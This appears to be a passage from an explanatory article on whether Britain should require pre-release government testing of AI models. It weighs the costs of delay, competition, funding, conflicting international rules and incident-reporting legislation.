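Developers object that compulsory tests would delay useful products. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output with each year of progress. At that rate, a 30-day delay to all AI progress would lower annual output by about £3 billion. Testing one model would cost far less, because people could keep using existing models during the review.

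A law could also limit the delay by letting the developer launch if the regulator has not objected within a fixed time. The institute's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a short deadline is possible for some subjects. A study of how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory would take longer, so regulators would have to let some research continue after release.

American developers may fear that Chinese competitors will catch up while they wait. The UK institute estimates that the best open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so a one-off 30-day review would use up between about a seventh and a quarter of that lead. That is a significant delay, but developers could avoid much of it by submitting models before they finish their own final checks.

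Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Metreweli put the institute's annual funding at £80 million, while the institute has usually given a figure of £66 million. Even the higher figure is 0.004% of her estimate of worldwide spending on AI. Small developers would find compulsory reviews harder to afford, so a law could exempt models below a set level of capability or computing power. Lawmakers would need to revise that threshold regularly, since cheaper models keep gaining abilities that only expensive ones used to have.

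Conflicting national rules are the most difficult problem. A developer might have to prepare different evidence for Washington, Brussels and London, then wait for each to finish. Governments could agree on common tests and accept one another's results, as medicines regulators already do in some cases. Each government would need to see enough of the others' evidence to trust it, which is harder now that the US center has stopped publishing reports.

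Common tests would not help if one government barred a company from sharing a model that another required it to submit. The two governments would have to settle that between themselves. They could do so through the Manchester Compact, but the G20 works by consensus, and its leaders are not due to meet under the British presidency until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then, and his government says it may introduce protections earlier.

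Incident reporting would be the easiest protection for Britain to introduce alone, because it does not delay releases or require developers to hand over models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also extend cyber security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. The government has promised only to review whether to include its own services, so an attack on a British government website like the one on Medicare's portal could still fall outside the new rules.
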